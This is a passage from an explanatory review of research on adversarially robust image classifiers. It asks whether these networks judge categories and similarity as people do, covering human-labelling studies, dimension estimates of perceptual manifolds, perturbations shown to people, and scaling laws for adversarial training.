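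Even a robust distance does not determine how large the perturbation set should be. Two-alternative judgements record only which image is closer, and the just-noticeable-difference task records when people detect any change. Neither shows when a picture stops depicting the same object, and a robust classifier may not put that boundary where people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 17 robust classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3% of images designed to make such networks disagree, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%.

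## Whether robust networks judge similarity as people do

Adversarial training directly shapes a network's category boundaries only near the training photographs. Robust networks might still put those boundaries where people do, because resisting small changes could push them towards the features that people use. Researchers have tested this mainly by optimising images against networks and showing the images to people.

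### Images that divide robust networks

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* studied four ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, all trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. The study made 1,008 images on which two of the four networks gave different answers, then asked people which answer was right.

Earlier work had optimised such images pixel by pixel, and when both networks were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the result. The researchers instead searched the inputs of BigGAN, a generative network that turns 128 random numbers and a mixture of class labels into a picture. For two networks f and g and two classes A and B, the search minimised

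−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives class A for image x. The sum is small only if f is confident in A while g is confident in B. An evolutionary search tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. It used no gradients, so flat gradients couldn't stall it. Four networks form six pairs, and eight classes, such as lion, golden retriever and race car, form 56 ordered pairs. The researchers kept the three images with the strongest disagreement for each combination.

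Sixty people each judged 168 images with no time limit. They chose between the two class labels and marked their answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image, and the majority of the other nine predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. Each network predicted people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to target that network. Agreement between the networks and people stayed near 50% even on images that all ten people labelled the same way.

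The two targeted networks always disagree, so whichever label a person picks matches exactly one of them. The four scores therefore have to average about 50%, however well or badly the networks match people overall. The experiment does show that none of the four networks stood out. All scored near 50%, whereas in the researchers' simulations, a network that shared people's preferences scored about 86% on its own images.

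Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in making the images, give a better measure of the overall gap. All of them agreed with people more often than expected by chance, on 60.7% to 73.2% of choices. The human ceiling, which is how often one person agreed with the majority, was 85.9% to 88.1%, depending on whether the majority included that person's own vote. The networks agreed with one another no more often than with people. The researchers chose images on which robust networks disagree, so the gap on ordinary photographs may well be smaller.

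More robust networks didn't agree with people more. The rank correlations between agreement and a network's size, clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD lay between −0.31 and 0.15, and none was statistically significant. But with 17 networks a rank correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. All 17 networks were also fairly robust, with PGD accuracies from 42% to 64%, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training had already made them agree with people more than ordinary networks do. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte found signs of this in 2020 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When an ordinary network and a robust one classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust one.

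### The perceptual manifold hypothesis

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, do find a relation with robustness, but they measure something else. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as all the images that the network confidently assigns to that class:

{ x in [0, 1]ᵈ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

They hypothesize that this set extends in far more directions than the set of images people would call a cat or a truck. If the network's set nearly fills the space of possible images, every photograph of a dog lies close to something the network confidently classifies as a cat. The title refers to "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

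To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises p(c | x). They clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1 after each step and stop once the probability passes the threshold. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting collection of images in two ways.

The participation ratio counts how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

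(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 1, 1 and 0 give 2.

The other estimate uses each sample's two nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension k, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ⁻ᵏ. For μ = 1.1, this holds for 83% of samples in two dimensions but only 15% in 20, because distances become more similar as the dimension grows. This method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

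| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | – |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | over 130,000 of 150,528 | – |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the estimated dimension fell as accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Salvatore and colleagues call the correlation clear but give no coefficient. They found the same trend among robust ImageNet networks. For most networks, the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from a few classes with unusually low participation ratios, between 80 and 140, were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

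CLIP showed the same mismatch. For each caption, the set contained images whose similarity to the caption was at least 0.6, whereas photographs typically reach about 0.3. The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and was about the same for a string of random letters.

### What the dimension estimates measure

The dimension estimates describe how widely the samples spread, which depends on how Salvatore and colleagues obtained them. Strictly speaking, the set itself has all 3,072 dimensions for any network whose confidence changes continuously, robust or not, because any image just inside the set is surrounded by a small ball of images that also belong to it. The same is true of people, who still see a cat after any sufficiently faint change to a photograph of one.

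For an ordinary network, a tiny change to the starting noise passes the threshold, so the samples are almost the same as the noise. The participation ratio formula gives about 3,063 for a million images of pure noise, nearly identical to the measured 3,060. The measured figure therefore mostly reflects the fact that almost any noise image is close to one the network confidently misclassifies. With a robust network, the search has to move further from the noise, which gives the samples more opportunity to become alike. Part of the correlation between dimension and robustness may therefore come from the sampling method.

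Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation with a simple geometric model. Two random points in the pixel cube differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 per coordinate. If a flat set extends freely in k of the d directions, one can move within it to cancel the difference in those directions. The remaining squared distance is then about

(d − k) / 6

The full model uses ellipsoids of limited size, which adds a second term. On CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions, so the distance falls from about 22 to 7. But an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, well below 7, so the model reproduces the trend without explaining why adversarial perturbations are so small.

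The measured distances from noise to the set followed the same trend and were strongly correlated with the distances from photographs. These results don't establish that a lower dimension causes robustness, because nobody had trained these networks to have a low dimension, and adversarial training could produce both properties. A direct test would be to reduce the dimension without adversarial training and then attack the network.

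### Where the findings conflict

Both papers used ImageNet networks from RobustBench, largely from the same publications. Among those networks, the estimated dimension falls as robustness increases, but agreement with people doesn't detectably rise. These findings conflict if the dimension is treated as a measure of how human-like a network is.

The results are otherwise compatible, because the experiments test different abilities. Salvatore and colleagues start from noise and, in effect, test whether a network confidently labels images that show nothing. The study with 60 participants used pictures with object-like forms and tested which of two objects a network recognizes in them. A network could learn to reject noise and still misplace the boundary between lions and golden retrievers.

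The two papers also make different claims, though both could be true. Salvatore and colleagues argue that full robustness is impossible unless the network's dimension is reduced to the human one. The participant study shows that partial robustness doesn't guarantee human-like categories. Both papers conclude that today's most robust networks are still far from human perception. The participant study is stronger evidence for this conclusion, because Salvatore and colleagues estimated the human dimension from photographs and asked no one to judge an image.

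### Adversarial perturbations shown to people

An attacker can calculate the gradient of a network but not of a person. A search without gradients isn't practical either, because a person would have to judge every candidate, and the evolutionary search above could evaluate up to 11,000 for a single image. Researchers therefore make perturbations using networks and test whether they carry over to people. Perturbations that carry over show that people are susceptible, but if none do, people may still have weaknesses that nobody knows how to find, as the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015.

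This biases many comparisons against the networks, because an ordinary attack targets them and not the viewer. The 17 additional networks in the participant study mostly avoid this problem because the search targeted neither them nor the people. The people still agreed with one another more.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran an early controlled test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They optimised each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, since perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. They also added a layer in front of each network to blur the image away from its centre, as the eye does. The ℓ∞ limit was 32/255, large enough to notice but too small to change which object a person with unlimited time would see.

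Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Two control conditions ruled out simpler explanations:

- Some images carried the same perturbation flipped upside down. It degrades the picture about as much, but its details no longer line up with the object.
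- Others showed an object from neither class, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". Every answer was wrong, so any preference for "dog" had to come from the perturbation.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the perturbations influenced people's choices. This is evidence that they contain some information that people also use at a glance. It doesn't show that people make the same errors when they can look carefully. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later reported that subtle perturbations that a viewer might well dismiss as an imaging artefact influenced people.

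Researchers also disagree about whether people can guess the label that a network gives an adversarial image, which is a different task from saying what the image shows. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) argued that they can, both for meaningless patterns that networks label confidently and for altered digits. The attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels in some of those digits, often hiding part of the digit. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributed most of the agreement between people and networks to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. Agreement fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers.

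In 2023, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks to design small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs that altered what people reported seeing. Perturbations made with these robust networks misled people more easily than those made with ordinary ones, and extra viewing time didn't always help. Robust networks must therefore use some of the features that people rely on. But this kind of experiment tests only changes that alter the network's output, so it can't detect changes that matter to people but leave that output the same.

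Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested what a network ignores by making metamers, synthetic images that produce nearly the same internal response in a network as a natural image. People couldn't recognise many of these images, but adversarial training of the network made its metamers easier for them to recognise. How well people recognised a network's metamers correlated closely with how well other networks recognised them, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. The participant study fits this pattern, since its four networks agreed with people more often (64.6% to 72.0%) on images that targeted other networks.

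### Scaling up adversarial training

If adversarial perturbations against robust networks also change what people see, no classifier can reach 100% accuracy on the usual benchmark, which counts the original label as correct. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimated the maximum achievable accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

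They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For perfect generated images it is

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / nᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, n is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains however large they become. The computation needed is proportional to N · n. With good training images, the formula implies that N and n should grow at about the same rate.

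Earlier record holders used networks that were too large for their data. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than the previous 267-million-weight network. The largest network in the same study reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Progress since has been slow, as the best network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28%.

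The fitted curve levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a network to reach that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with over 10²¹ for their best network. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and it assumes that architectures and training methods stay the same.

They then examined the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions. The three people got about 64% right on average. If they labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The three people did much better on the clean versions of the same images, so low resolution alone doesn't explain the errors.

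Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, meaning the original label no longer fit. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label or one gave it with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network. One attacked horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. These invalid images occurred at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255, well below the 16/255 and 25/255 used in earlier examples on photographs.

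Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This correction may favour the network, because AutoAttack returns one successful perturbation per photograph, and a milder one might also fool the network while people still see the original object. A fair test would search for errors only among images to which people still give the original label, which requires a model of human judgement or many more human raters.

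The close match between the predicted plateau and the human estimate is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are a very small sample. The human figure also doesn't measure accuracy under attack in the usual sense, because AutoAttack optimised the images against the network. An attack that targeted people directly would presumably lower it.

### Training on human judgements

The reverse question is whether training networks to match people makes them robust, and the evidence from learned distances is discouraging. DreamSim combines three networks and learns from people's choices, but two of those networks withstood attacks better on their own than DreamSim did. Adversarial training, by contrast, brought CLIP closer to people without using any of their judgements.

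One likely reason is that similarity judgements cover only the images people saw. An attacker can search all other images, including those with faint pixel patterns that no one would think to put in a survey. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues used such judgements on a larger scale, training a teacher network to imitate them and then using it to fine-tune existing vision networks. The fine-tuned networks matched people's judgements better and performed better on images unlike their training data. However, unusual images are a much weaker test than an attacker's search for the worst perturbation.

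Generative training might help without using human judgements, because it also teaches a network which images are plausible. Chang Ortega and colleagues isolated its effect with joint energy-based models, which use a classifier's ordinary scores f_y(x) for two purposes. The probability of class y is the usual

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ exp(f_c(x))

with the sum over all classes c. The same sum also serves as a measure of how plausible the image itself is:

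p(x) ∝ Σ exp(f_c(x))

Adding a constant to every score changes p(x) but not p(y | x), so ordinary training does not constrain the overall level of the scores. Generative training raises that level for real images and lowers it for images the network generates. In principle, this could teach a network to treat the noise images in a perceptual manifold as implausible.

They trained 11 versions of each network, with the weight on the generative goal ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The best weight depended on which human behaviour was being compared. It was about 0.3 for using the same image regions as people, 0.5 to 0.6 for most of the tests, and 0.8 for reproducing how people's labels are spread over ambiguous CIFAR-10 images. The best mixed networks still differed greatly from people on pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, following the shape in about 70%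 of cases, compared with about 96% for people.

None of the six tests used an adversarial attack. The robustness test used changes such as noise, blur and rotation, so the effect on robustness to worst-case perturbations is unknown. Running AutoAttack on the 11 CIFAR-10 networks would be a fairly clean test, since they differ only in the training goal. Results for the ImageNet versions would be harder to interpret because those networks receive each image through a separate, fixed encoder, and an attack might succeed by exploiting the encoder alone.
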